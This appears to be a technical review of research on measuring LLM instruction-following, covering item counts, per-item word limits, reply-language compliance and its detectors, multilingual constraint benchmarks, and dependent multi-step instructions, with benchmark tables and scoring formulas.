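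Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity contained the right answer. They fitted a linear formula to predict the length of the list from a model's activity just before it answered. When the models answered wrongly, the formula still gave the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, so information about the length was usually present even though the models' final steps produced a different number.

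Correcting those steps directly had limited success. Reversing and halving the output of one late layer fixed 20% to 25% of the odd-length failures in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes similar mistakes. In a wider test on Qwen 2.5-32B, the same change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Requiring the models to enumerate the items before giving the total worked far better. With this prompt, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B reached 98% to 100% accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items. OLMo 2-32B, which had failed on almost all such lists when it answered directly, reached 97% on odd lengths and 100% on even ones. Rephrasing the question did not fix Qwen's and Gemma's errors. The improvement from enumeration fits the idea that numbering helps a model produce a list of the right length, since the running count is written in the text in both cases. However,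 the experiment did not test list production.

These models are old for late 2026, so the study is poor evidence about how well leading models count. It is more useful to evaluators who want a small open model to check item counts. Even on lists of five common words, accuracy ranged from 35% to 100% across the seven models. It would be better to count the items with a program, or at least to have the judge model write them out before counting.

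### Constraints on every item

"List exactly five options, each under ten words" combines an item count with a word limit on each item. Wen and colleagues describe such constraints by their scope (the part of the response the constraint governs), target (what to measure there) and range (the allowed values).

| Constraint | Scope | Target | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five options | whole response | number of items | exactly 5 |
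| Each under ten words | every item | number of words | at most 9 |

A single item that is too long breaks the second constraint. If each item independently meets the limit with probability *q*, all *n* items meet it with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. At 95% per item, a list of five passes 77% of the time and a list of ten passes 60% of the time. A requirement on every item counts as one constraint in the score but can be as hard to meet as several.

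The test results fit this. Seed-2.0-Pro met 75.1% of the constraints that apply to the whole response and 59.8% of those that apply to each unit, such as each item, sentence or paragraph. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 62.5% and 49.2%. The two groups of constraints also differ in what they measure, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

Checking these constraints is harder too, because a program has to find the items before it can measure them. For "10 titles, each containing 8 words", the titles might be in bullets, in quotation marks or on separate lines. Wen and colleagues have a judge model write a small program to suit each response, run it, and use the output to reach a verdict. They compared the method with human labels on 5,350 constraints:

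| Judge model | Fixed rules | Judge alone | Judge with its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.9% | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

The program helps the weaker judge most.

The same measurements can provide partial credit in training. With a pass-or-fail reward, a response with one long item out of five scores no better than a response with five long items, so the model gets little guidance. Wen and colleagues instead score each item as

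$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{3d}{s}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance from the allowed range and *s* reflects the size of the limit. For a maximum of nine words, *s* is 4.5, the midpoint between zero and nine. An eleven-word item is two words over and scores 0.26, while an item within the limit scores 1. The constraint's score is the geometric mean of its items' scores, so four good items and the eleven-word one give 0.26<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 0.77. The final reward combines these scores in such a way that near misses can never outweigh meeting one more constraint in full.

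Training with this reward raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on every-unit constraints from 40.8% to 57.1%. Training on the same data with pass-or-fail credit for each constraint raised it to 56.1%, so partial credit added only one point. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, partial credit added 5.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on these constraints, not from partial credit. The judge model that scored the test also supplied the training rewards, which could have inflated the results. However, Qwen3-8B's all-constraints pass rate also rose from 31.0% to 53.7% on IFBench, where programs check the responses.

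## Requiring a reply language

Models that write good Spanish sometimes answer in English when told to "Write the whole reply in Spanish", even though the constraint seems easy and requires no counting. A program that checks the language can also misjudge replies that anyone who reads Spanish would judge correctly at once.

### Implied and stated requests

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monolingual from cross-lingual requests. In a monolingual request, such as "Sugiere formas de ahorrar agua", the user expects an answer in Spanish without asking for one. In a cross-lingual request, such as "Suggest ways to save water. Reply in Spanish", the user has to ask for Spanish because the prompt is in English. Strictly speaking, only the cross-lingual request includes an added constraint.

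Good monolingual results do not guarantee good cross-lingual ones. Cohere's Command R model kept to the right language in 98.6% of its monolingual replies but only 68.1% of its cross-lingual replies.

A prompt can also contain text, such as a passage pasted from a website, in a language the user does not want in the reply. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) added distracting Hindi text to factual questions, and 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses switched to the Hindi script. An exact-match check put the share of false answers at 71%. A manual review then covered 148 switched responses to questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text, and found that 120 were still correct. The exact-match check had marked these false because they were in the wrong script, and counting them as correct lowered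 the share of false answers to 47%.

### Whole responses, lines and words

Marchisio and colleagues distinguish three sizes of failure:

| Failure | Possible reply to "Suggest ways to save water. Reply in Spanish." |
|---|---|
| Whole response | Take shorter showers. Fix leaking taps. |
| Line | Toma duchas más cortas.<br>Fix leaking taps. |
| Word | Toma showers más cortas. Repara los grifos que gotean. |

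A model can get a single word in the wrong language because it picks each token from a ranked set of candidates, some of which can belong to another language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined the points where Qwen3-8B made this error in translations. At those points, a token in the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but the top three included one in the right language 99% of the time.

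Zhang and colleagues then trained a small filter that blocks tokens from unsuitable scripts. It cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. A prompt that explained the problem and gave an example reduced the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB) to measure these failures in 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts and more than 4,000 cross-lingual ones. Each cross-lingual prompt is in English and contains an instruction to reply in one of the other 14 languages, such as "Respond in French".

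The benchmark has two main measures. Let *R* be the set of all responses, *E<sub>L</sub>* the responses with at least one line in the wrong language, and *E<sub>W</sub>* those with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are

$$\text{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|}\qquad\qquad \text{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}$$

The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the responses that passed the line check. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a line in the wrong language, and 8 of the other 80 contain a stray word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is then 80% and the WPR is 90%. Multiplying the two gives the share of responses with neither fault, 72%.

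Marchisio and colleagues also combine the two rates into a harmonic mean, which is about 85% in this example. It helps expose a model that does very badly on one measure, but it overstates the share of responses that are entirely in the right language.

For Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, the word check looks for English dictionary words. For languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks only for characters from outside that alphabet, so "Toma showers más cortas" passes despite the English word.

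These are some of the original line-level results:

| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Llama 3 70B failed mainly by answering in English. It passed on every English prompt and on none of the Korean ones. Its successor almost never made this mistake when the prompt was in the required language, but it still failed nearly a fifth of the explicit requests for a particular language.

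Marchisio and colleagues stopped every response at 100 tokens, so a later switch to English would not affect the score. Even the best scores are therefore weak evidence that a model keeps to the requested language in a long reply.

### Scores of newer models

By early 2025, most large models scored around 90% on the cross-lingual prompts. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) gives an LPR of 93.0% for Command A and Qwen 2.5 72B, 91.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 91.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 90.6% for DeepSeek V3. Command R+ Refresh came first with 95.5%. Cohere created both the Command models and the benchmark, so it may have paid more attention to this kind of failure than other developers did. GPT-4o scored 88.9% in this report and 92.4% in the original paper, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

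Some of the remaining failures may be errors by the language detector. Indonesian had the lowest score for six of the nine models in Cohere's comparison, including 78.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and a detector could easily confuse them. Detector errors cannot fully explain the low scores, though, because Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1% in Indonesian.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the LCB because its detector made mistakes and some of its prompts called for more than one language. They tested translation from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai instead. They kept only sentences whose reference translation had no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error. The table shows the share of responses with at least one character from the wrong script:

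| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

A response entirely in English would also contain Latin letters, so GPT-5-Chat answered in English at most 0.67% of the time. Translation is an easy test, though, because the target language is the point of the task and hard to overlook.

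Small open models still have more trouble. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found stray languages in the output of several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For example, Llama-3.1-8B put Ukrainian words into an answer to a Korean prompt. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the LCB on six models with up to about 4 billion parameters and compared the results with scores on seven other tasks. Language failures were not consistently related to performance on those tasks.

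All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 probably fail less often.

### Where language detectors fail

The LCB identifies languages with fastText, a small classifier trained on labelled text. An evaluator can run fastText on each line or on the whole response, or can sort individual tokens by script using their Unicode characters. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports all three. Checking the whole response can miss a single line in another language, but checking line by line gives the classifier less text to work with.

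Short lines are a problem when a prompt also sets an item count. Since fastText is unreliable on short text, the LCB applies it only to lines of more than four words. "Take shorter showers" has three words, so a list of such items could be entirely in English and still pass the line check. Marchisio and colleagues avoided this by removing prompts that ask for lists, code, equations or one-word answers. An evaluator who combines "exactly five options" with "reply in Spanish" can't remove the lists, and should join the items into one text before identifying the language.

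Foreign words are often correct in a reply. A Japanese writer may well use "AI" in a Japanese sentence, and Python code contains English keywords. Choo and colleagues therefore scored their models in two ways, one treating English as neutral and the other treating all English as an error. The first method is closer to what users want, but it can't detect a model that wrongly switches to English.

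They also use "word pass rate" differently from the LCB. Theirs is the share of words in the right script, while the LCB's is the share of responses without a wrong word. If every response has 100 words and one of them is foreign, the first measure gives 99% and the second gives 0%.

Checking the script alone can't separate Spanish from English, because both use the Latin alphabet. Language detectors are also less reliable for languages with little text online. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), the detector GlotLID recognised 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 63% of its texts in Fongbe, a West African language, as Fongbe. When GlotLID gave Fongbe texts from Gemini and GPT-4o Mini another label, it was most often English, Yoruba or French. Gemini may have mixed languages or the detector may have failed, and only someone who reads Fongbe could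 tell which.

### Human judgments of 972 responses

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compare automatic labels with human readers' judgments. They varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language in which they later asked the model whether its answer was correct. Each could be English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi. The questions came from two sets of short factual questions and one multiple-choice set.

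The team put the questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 in three sizes (3B, 7B and 14B), Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Aya Expanse 8B. The five reviewers, all authors of the paper, read a sample of the responses. The final sample of 972 leaves out Qwen3-8B, whose responses the team had to regenerate after the review.

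| Reviewers' judgment | Share |
|---|---|
| In the requested language | 61.4% |
| In another language | 15.4% |
| Mixed | 9.5% |
| Indeterminate | 12.7% |
| Empty or a refusal | 1.0% |

The tasks themselves caused most of the indeterminate responses. The multiple-choice prompt required an option letter followed by a short justification, and a model that wrote only "B" had not used any particular language. Another prompt asked for one to three words if possible, and an answer such as "Paris" is the same in English and French. Without the indeterminate and empty responses, compliance rises to 71%. An evaluator can avoid most of this uncertainty by choosing base tasks that need at least a full sentence.

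Compliance ranged from 43.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 70.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Requests for English had the lowest compliance rate, 34.0%, compared with 76.5% for Chinese. So models can fail to use English when asked, even though they often fall back on it when they should not.

Yeom and colleagues labeled all 1,036,800 responses with a program that identifies the language of each line or sentence from its script or, for text in the Latin alphabet, with fastText. The program ignores short strings whose language is unclear and passes a response if at least 75% of the remaining letters are in the requested language.

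The program agreed with the reviewers on 85.6% of the sample. The reviewers failed about one in seven of the responses that it passed. It rarely detected mixing, which is unsurprising because a response that is four-fifths Korean and one-fifth English passes the 75% threshold. The threshold is suitable for identifying the main language of each response, but not for testing whether a model obeyed "write the whole reply in Korean".

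When the requested language was not English, the models' accuracy on one set of factual questions was 11.7 percentage points higher if the question was in English. Among responses that the program labelled as compliant, the advantage was 8.1 points, because part of the original advantage came from correct answers given in English instead of the requested language.

### Other constraints in other languages

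Two benchmarks test whether models still meet other constraints when they work in a language other than English.

In *XIFBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote versions of 93 base instructions with zero to five added constraints, 558 instructions in all, and translated each into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4o then checked every response against a list of yes-or-no requirements, and agreed with human annotators 94.7% of the time. The lists are the same for every language, so they cover things such as content, style, format and length, but not the reply language.

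Each cell gives the per-constraint pass rate, then the all-constraints pass rate, with every requirement on the list counted as a constraint:

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3% / 78.1% | 92.0% / 71.7% | 89.5% / 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6% / 76.9% | 92.8% / 73.8% | 90.8% / 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.7% / 70.9% | 80.9% / 42.7% | 73.4% / 34.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 90.5% / 67.7% | 82.3% / 51.3% | 40.9% / 10.4% |

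All four models perform similarly in English but differ widely in Swahili. Small losses on single requirements also add up. GPT-4o's rate of meeting individual requirements was only 2.8 points lower in Swahili than in English, but its rate of meeting all constraints was 11.3 points lower. Li and colleagues examined three models more closely and found that compliance held up best across languages for constraints on format and numbers, and suffered most for those on style and on an assumed role or setting. A change of language should therefore reduce compliance with an item count less than compliance with a request for a humorous tone.

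*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages. Its benchmark, MaXIFE, has 795 base tasks in each language, with one to three constraints per task and 1,667 constraints in total. Programs check most of the 47 constraint types, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the rest. The scores below include partial credit. Liu and colleagues grouped the languages by available resources, including online text, language software and number of speakers.

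| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.2% | 58.7% | 31.5% |

Scores vary widely within the groups. GPT-4o scored higher in Swedish (89.6%) than in English (86.2%), but only 39.5% in Quechua, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.2%.

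The prompt and reply share a language in these results, so a low score could mean that the model misunderstood the prompt or that it could not write a suitable reply. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same tasks in English and asked for replies in the other 22 languages. Its score for low-resource languages rose from 31.5% to 52.7%, while its score for high-resource languages stayed at about 68%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 16, which suggests that more than half of it came from trouble understanding the prompts. But the combined score does not show how many replies were in the requested language, and replies in English could account for some of the gain.

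For a weak model, then, English instructions can improve compliance with other constraints in a less widely used language. But the LCB results show that models are more likely to reply in the wrong language when the prompt is in English. An evaluator should report the reply language separately from the other constraints to see both effects.

### New definitions for words, capitals and keywords

Some constraints change their meaning, or lose it, in another language. Li and colleagues left out word counts, capital letters and alliteration for this reason. An evaluator who wants to keep such constraints has to define them again:

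| Constraint | Problem | Possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words | Set a limit on characters, or specify the program that splits the text into words |
| No capital letters | Arabic, Chinese and Hindi have no capitals, so every reply passes | Use it only for alphabets with capitals |
| Use the word "water" twice | Russian has *voda*, *vodu* and *vody*, depending on the grammar | List the accepted forms |
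| No commas | Chinese and Arabic commas are different characters from the English one | List every character that counts as a comma |
| Exactly five numbered items | A Bengali reply may use Bengali numerals | Accept the numerals of the reply language |

MaXIFE's programs allow for Bengali numerals and for the wider punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese, but some scores still vary widely by constraint type. In *MaXIFE*'s (2025) detailed results for Armenian, GPT-4o scored 88.0% on length and 74.0% on keywords but 38.4% on punctuation. Armenian has its own punctuation marks, including a full stop that looks like a colon, so a human reader should check a sample of such failures before the evaluator attributes them to the model.

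Errors in scoring can make a model look much worse in one language than in another when it performs almost equally well in both. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined a multilingual test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. Changing only the pattern that extracts the final answer from the response raised the French score to 91.2%. Correcting the test data as well raised it to 98.8%, compared with 99.6% in English.

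### The language of the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before the answer, and the two can be in different languages. A user who asks for a reply in Spanish usually cares only about the answer, so the checker should remove the reasoning first. Otherwise, it may fail a correct Spanish answer because the model reasoned in English. In the study by Yeom and colleagues, two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's first set of responses ran out of tokens before the reasoning ended, leaving no final answer to check. The team turned the reasoning off and generated the responses again.

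Developers can control the language of the reasoning separately. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained Qwen3 models to reason in a specified language while answering in the language of the prompt. They measured compliance for each part on translated school maths problems:

| Model and prompt language | Reasoning | Answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1-Qwen3-4B, Chinese | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
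| x1-Qwen3-4B, Swahili | 99.6% | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| x1-Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 100% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| x1-Qwen3-32B, Swahili | 99.6% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

The models almost always reasoned in the specified language, but they often failed to answer Swahili prompts in Swahili. The original Qwen3 models had this weakness before the training, answering in Swahili 26.4%, 49.6% and 64.0% of the time, in order of size. The training reduced the 14B model's answer compliance on Bengali prompts from 97.6% to 70.8%.

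Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning during training, and that rewarding it for using one language measurably lowered its performance. An evaluator who needs only the visible answer to be in Spanish should therefore leave the language of the reasoning unconstrained.

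## Adding a second instruction that depends on the first

In a two-hop instruction, the second step depends on the result of the first. If a model is asked to "list five options, then translate the cheapest into Spanish", it has nothing to translate until it has written the list. "List five options and reply in Spanish" is not a two-hop instruction, because a model can meet either constraint without the other, for example by listing five options in English or only three in Spanish.

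Two-hop instructions come in two forms. In one, the model acts on something it has already written, as in the translation example, so a checker can find the first result in the reply. In the other, the model has to work out what the user wants before it can obey. For example, "Reply in the official language of Brazil" requires Portuguese without naming it, and the word "Portuguese" may never appear in the reply. Once the model has identified the language, it only has to follow an ordinary reply-language constraint.

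Papers mostly use the terms sequential, chained or multi-step instructions. These terms also cover steps that only have to come in a certain order, such as "list five options, then explain why saving water matters". An evaluator can test for dependence by checking whether a different result in the first step would change the correct answer to the second. It would if the first step is to find the cheapest option and the second is to translate it, but the reasons for saving water are the same whichever options are listed.

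### Scoring each step

Suppose a model completes the first step on 90 of 100 prompts and the second step on 80% of those 90. It completes both on 72:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

The 80% applies only to prompts on which the first step succeeded. If the evaluator instead tests translation separately, on ready-made lists, the pass rate may differ, and multiplying it by the first step's pass rate may give the wrong overall rate.

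Another model might complete the first step on 75 prompts and the second on 96% of those, so it also completes both steps on 72. This model mostly needs to improve at making the list, while the first needs to improve mostly at translating, but a check of the final output gives both the same score.

Such a check can also pass a response whose first step was wrong. *PACIFIC* (2025), a framework for generating instruction tests that programs can check, includes instructions that each act on the previous answer. One asks for the next prime number. Another asks for the day of the week whose index is the remainder after dividing by 7, with Sunday as 0. Starting from 112, the correct answers are 113 and Monday. Here are four possible responses:

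| First answer | Second answer | First step | Second step, given the model's own number | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | Monday | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 113 | Tuesday | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 121 | Tuesday | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 127 | Monday | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The third response gives 121, which is not prime, but correctly names Tuesday as the day for 121. An evaluator who compares both answers with 113 and Monday would count this one mistake as two failures. The fourth response skips 113 and gives the next prime, 127, which happens to lead to Monday as well.

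The evaluator should score the first step, the second step given the model's own first result, and the whole chain. If the first step produces nothing usable, the evaluator should leave the second unscored. For longer procedures, the evaluator needs the correct value for every step, because a late step may use a result from much earlier. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) provides these values for 55,000 arithmetic examples by using a program to run each procedure.

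No program can fully check a response to "list five options, then translate the cheapest". A person or judge model has to compare the translation with the option the model chose. The choice and the translation should get separate scores, so that a perfect translation of the second-cheapest option passes for translation but fails for choice.

### SIFo's four kinds of task

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, tested chains in which each instruction depends on earlier ones. They made 800 prompts, 200 for each of four tasks, with about four instructions per prompt. The scores are the share of prompts on which the final answer was correct:

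| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text modification | Insert, replace and delete words in a short passage | 42.5% | 34.0% | 18.0% |
| Question answering | Answer a question about a passage, edit the passage accordingly, and repeat | 37.5% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| Mathematics | Solve a school problem in stages | 91.5% | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| Security rules | Carry out only the commands that the current passwords or permissions allow | 77.0% | 82.0% | 72.5% |

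If a prompt has four equally hard steps, a score of 91.5% means the model gets each step right about 98% of the time, and a score of 42.5% means about 81%. GPT-4 was therefore fairly reliable at short chains of school mathematics but often failed at exact edits. Some models confused neighbouring instructions. For example, when told to delete "the", Llama 3 70B also deleted "film", which appeared only in the next instruction.

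Every model's accuracy fell from one step to the next. Some decline is inevitable when errors carry forward, so the drop is not evidence that the later instructions were harder in themselves.

Chen and colleagues' results show that a model can give a correct final answer without following the whole chain, although they treat such an answer as proof that it did. Llama 3 70B passed 36 of the 200 text-modification prompts. It followed an average of 0.40 instructions before its first error, or about 80 across all 200 prompts. Every prompt has at least three instructions, so at most 26 of the passes can have been free of errors, and at least 10 must have failed an earlier check. A later edit may have removed the mistake, or the final check may have been too lenient, since it only tests whether the expected words appear in the response.

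Scoring whole chains can also rank test-takers differently from scoring individual answers. In *LoCt-Instruct* (Sun, Sakai and colleagues, 2025), models answered chains of related questions by choosing from a shared pool of options. GPT-4o, given one worked example and told to reason step by step, got 65.3% of chains entirely right, while two graduate-level participants got 74%. With partial credit, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, at 88.2% to 86.6%. The participants answered only 50 chains between them, so neither gap is strong evidence that either did better.

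### Steps that only have to come in order

Models can fail a sequence simply by leaving out a step. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, asked small open models to repeat a question and then answer it, and counted by hand how many of 100 responses did each. They compared models trained on Alpaca, a public set of mostly single instructions, with models trained on a version of Alpaca that had extra steps added:

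| Model and training | Repeated | Answered | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, single instructions | 64% | 56% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B, sequential instructions | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B, single instructions | 33% | 69% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B, sequential instructions | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The models trained on single instructions often dropped part of the request, and the training mostly fixed this. However, a model can answer a question without repeating it, so the test measures whether a model omits part of the request, not whether it can use an earlier result.

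The same is true of a second test, in which the models had to translate a passage and question into English before answering. Llama-3-8B, trained on single instructions, answered 38.5% of the questions correctly but attempted both steps only 5.4% of the time. In at least 33% of its responses, it skipped the translation and still got the answer right. Sequential training raised the share of responses that attempted both steps to 75.7%, but raised the share of correct answers only to 44.7%. A score based on the answers alone would not have shown most of the improvement in following the instruction.

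Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, studied the order of steps by giving models the same trivia questions in different arrangements. In the baseline, the model got one question at a time. In a linear prompt, each question ended with a direction to go to the next one. In a jumping prompt, the direction led to a question elsewhere in the list. Both kinds of prompt had 10 to 300 questions, and the model had to return all its answers in the order it visited the questions.

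| Model | One question | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

Jaffe and colleagues report a drop of "up to 72%" from the baseline, measured in percentage points. That figure combines the effects of a long list and of jumping. Comparing the linear and jumping prompts isolates the effect of jumping, which lowers gpt-oss-120b's score by about 41 points.

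The scoring can also count one mistake many times. If a model skips a question, its later answers move up by one place and may all be marked wrong. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, came from answering the wrong question. In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) later tried prompts that made the model plan its route or gave it one. These prompts raised the share of steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%.

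The trivia answers do not depend on one another, although the model must follow each direction to find the next question. RIFT therefore tests whether a model can keep its place in a long list, and is weak evidence about two-step instructions. Nearly all the correct answers to jumping prompts came within the first 20 or so questions, which suggests that short sequences are much easier. Still, it is safer to write the steps in the order the model should carry them out.

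### ComplexBench's chains and branches

ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, has 1,150 instructions that combine constraints in three basic ways:

- **And:** all the constraints apply at once.
- **Chain:** the model completes several tasks in order.
- **Selection:** a condition decides which instructions apply.

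Nested instructions put one of these inside another. In one example, the model first describes the *Mona Lisa*. If the painting contains an animal, the model must then describe the animal in Chinese. If not, the model must give the year it was painted, then the background, then the impact. Selection resembles "reply in the official language of Brazil" because the model has to determine a fact before it can follow the instruction.

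ComplexBench scores each response with yes-or-no questions, some of which depend on others. Let *r<sub>q</sub>* be 1 if the answer to question *q* is yes and 0 if it is no, and let *D*(*q*) be the questions on which *q* depends. The adjusted result is

$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in D(q)} r_p$$

The final score is the share of all questions with an adjusted result of 1. In the *Mona Lisa* example, a model that wrongly treats the painting as containing an animal fails seven of the ten questions, the one about the animal and the six that depend on it. A response that leaves out the year also fails the questions about background and impact, even though a model can write about both without giving the year.

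Wen, Ke and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences on 500 pairs of responses. Scores that included the dependencies agreed with people 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for scores that didn't. This modestly supports using the dependencies to decide which response is better overall, but including them overstates how many separate mistakes a model makes.

| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Selection and chain |
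|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 78.0% | 72.4% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8% | 73.3% | 70.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 50.5% |

The scoring accounts for part of the drop from left to right. If a model passes each question 90% of the time, independently, it gets credit for a question that depends on three others only about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The columns also contain different tasks.

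A stricter test groups instructions that differ only in the condition, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. A model that always follows the same branch cannot pass every instruction in a group. On instructions with nested selections, GPT-4 passed every instruction in only 14.9% of groups.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2% when it received the steps in separate turns instead of in one request. Wen, Ke and colleagues attribute the drop to errors building up between turns.

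Later open models score somewhat higher on the benchmark. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 80.0% overall for GPT-4 in the original results.

### Working out the constraint first

Yang, Yang and colleagues also built a test in which the model has to infer some constraints from facts, calculations or conditions. A simple example would be "give as many options as there are days in a week". Qwen3-235B met 59.3% of the constraints but met all of them on only 21.4% of prompts. After training on similar data, the smaller Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 57.6% of prompts, up from 21.4%, but its ComplexBench score rose by only 3.2 points, so much of the gain may be specific to this style of prompt.

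These results do not separate trouble inferring a constraint from trouble obeying it. An evaluator can do so with three prompts:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What is the official language of Brazil? | Knowing the fact |
| Suggest ways to save water. Reply in Portuguese. | Obeying the stated constraint |
| Suggest ways to save water. Reply in the official language of Brazil. | Combining the two |

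A model that passes the first two and fails the third has trouble combining the steps. Researchers studying factual questions call the same pattern the compositionality gap, in which a model knows two facts separately but fails a question that needs both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Press and colleagues.

Brazil is an easy case because "Brazil" and "Portuguese" often appear together in text, so the model may not need a separate first step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded such questions from their test. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because it has often seen the actress's name near that country's.

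Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tried to rule out shortcuts with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and GPT-4 got 9.7%. The two newer models reached these scores only when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and without this filler they scored 46% and 17%. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off directly, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Newer models have improved further, and GPT-6 Astra can answer some four-hop and five-hop questions without written reasoning.

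Some of those failures could occur because the model doesn't know a fact. *ImplicitHop* (2026) rules this out by using only facts the models knew. With reasoning off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. For these models, combining facts from memory was much harder than combining facts in the prompt. An instruction to act on a list already in the reply is closer to the easier task, while working out "the official language of Brazil" relies on memory.

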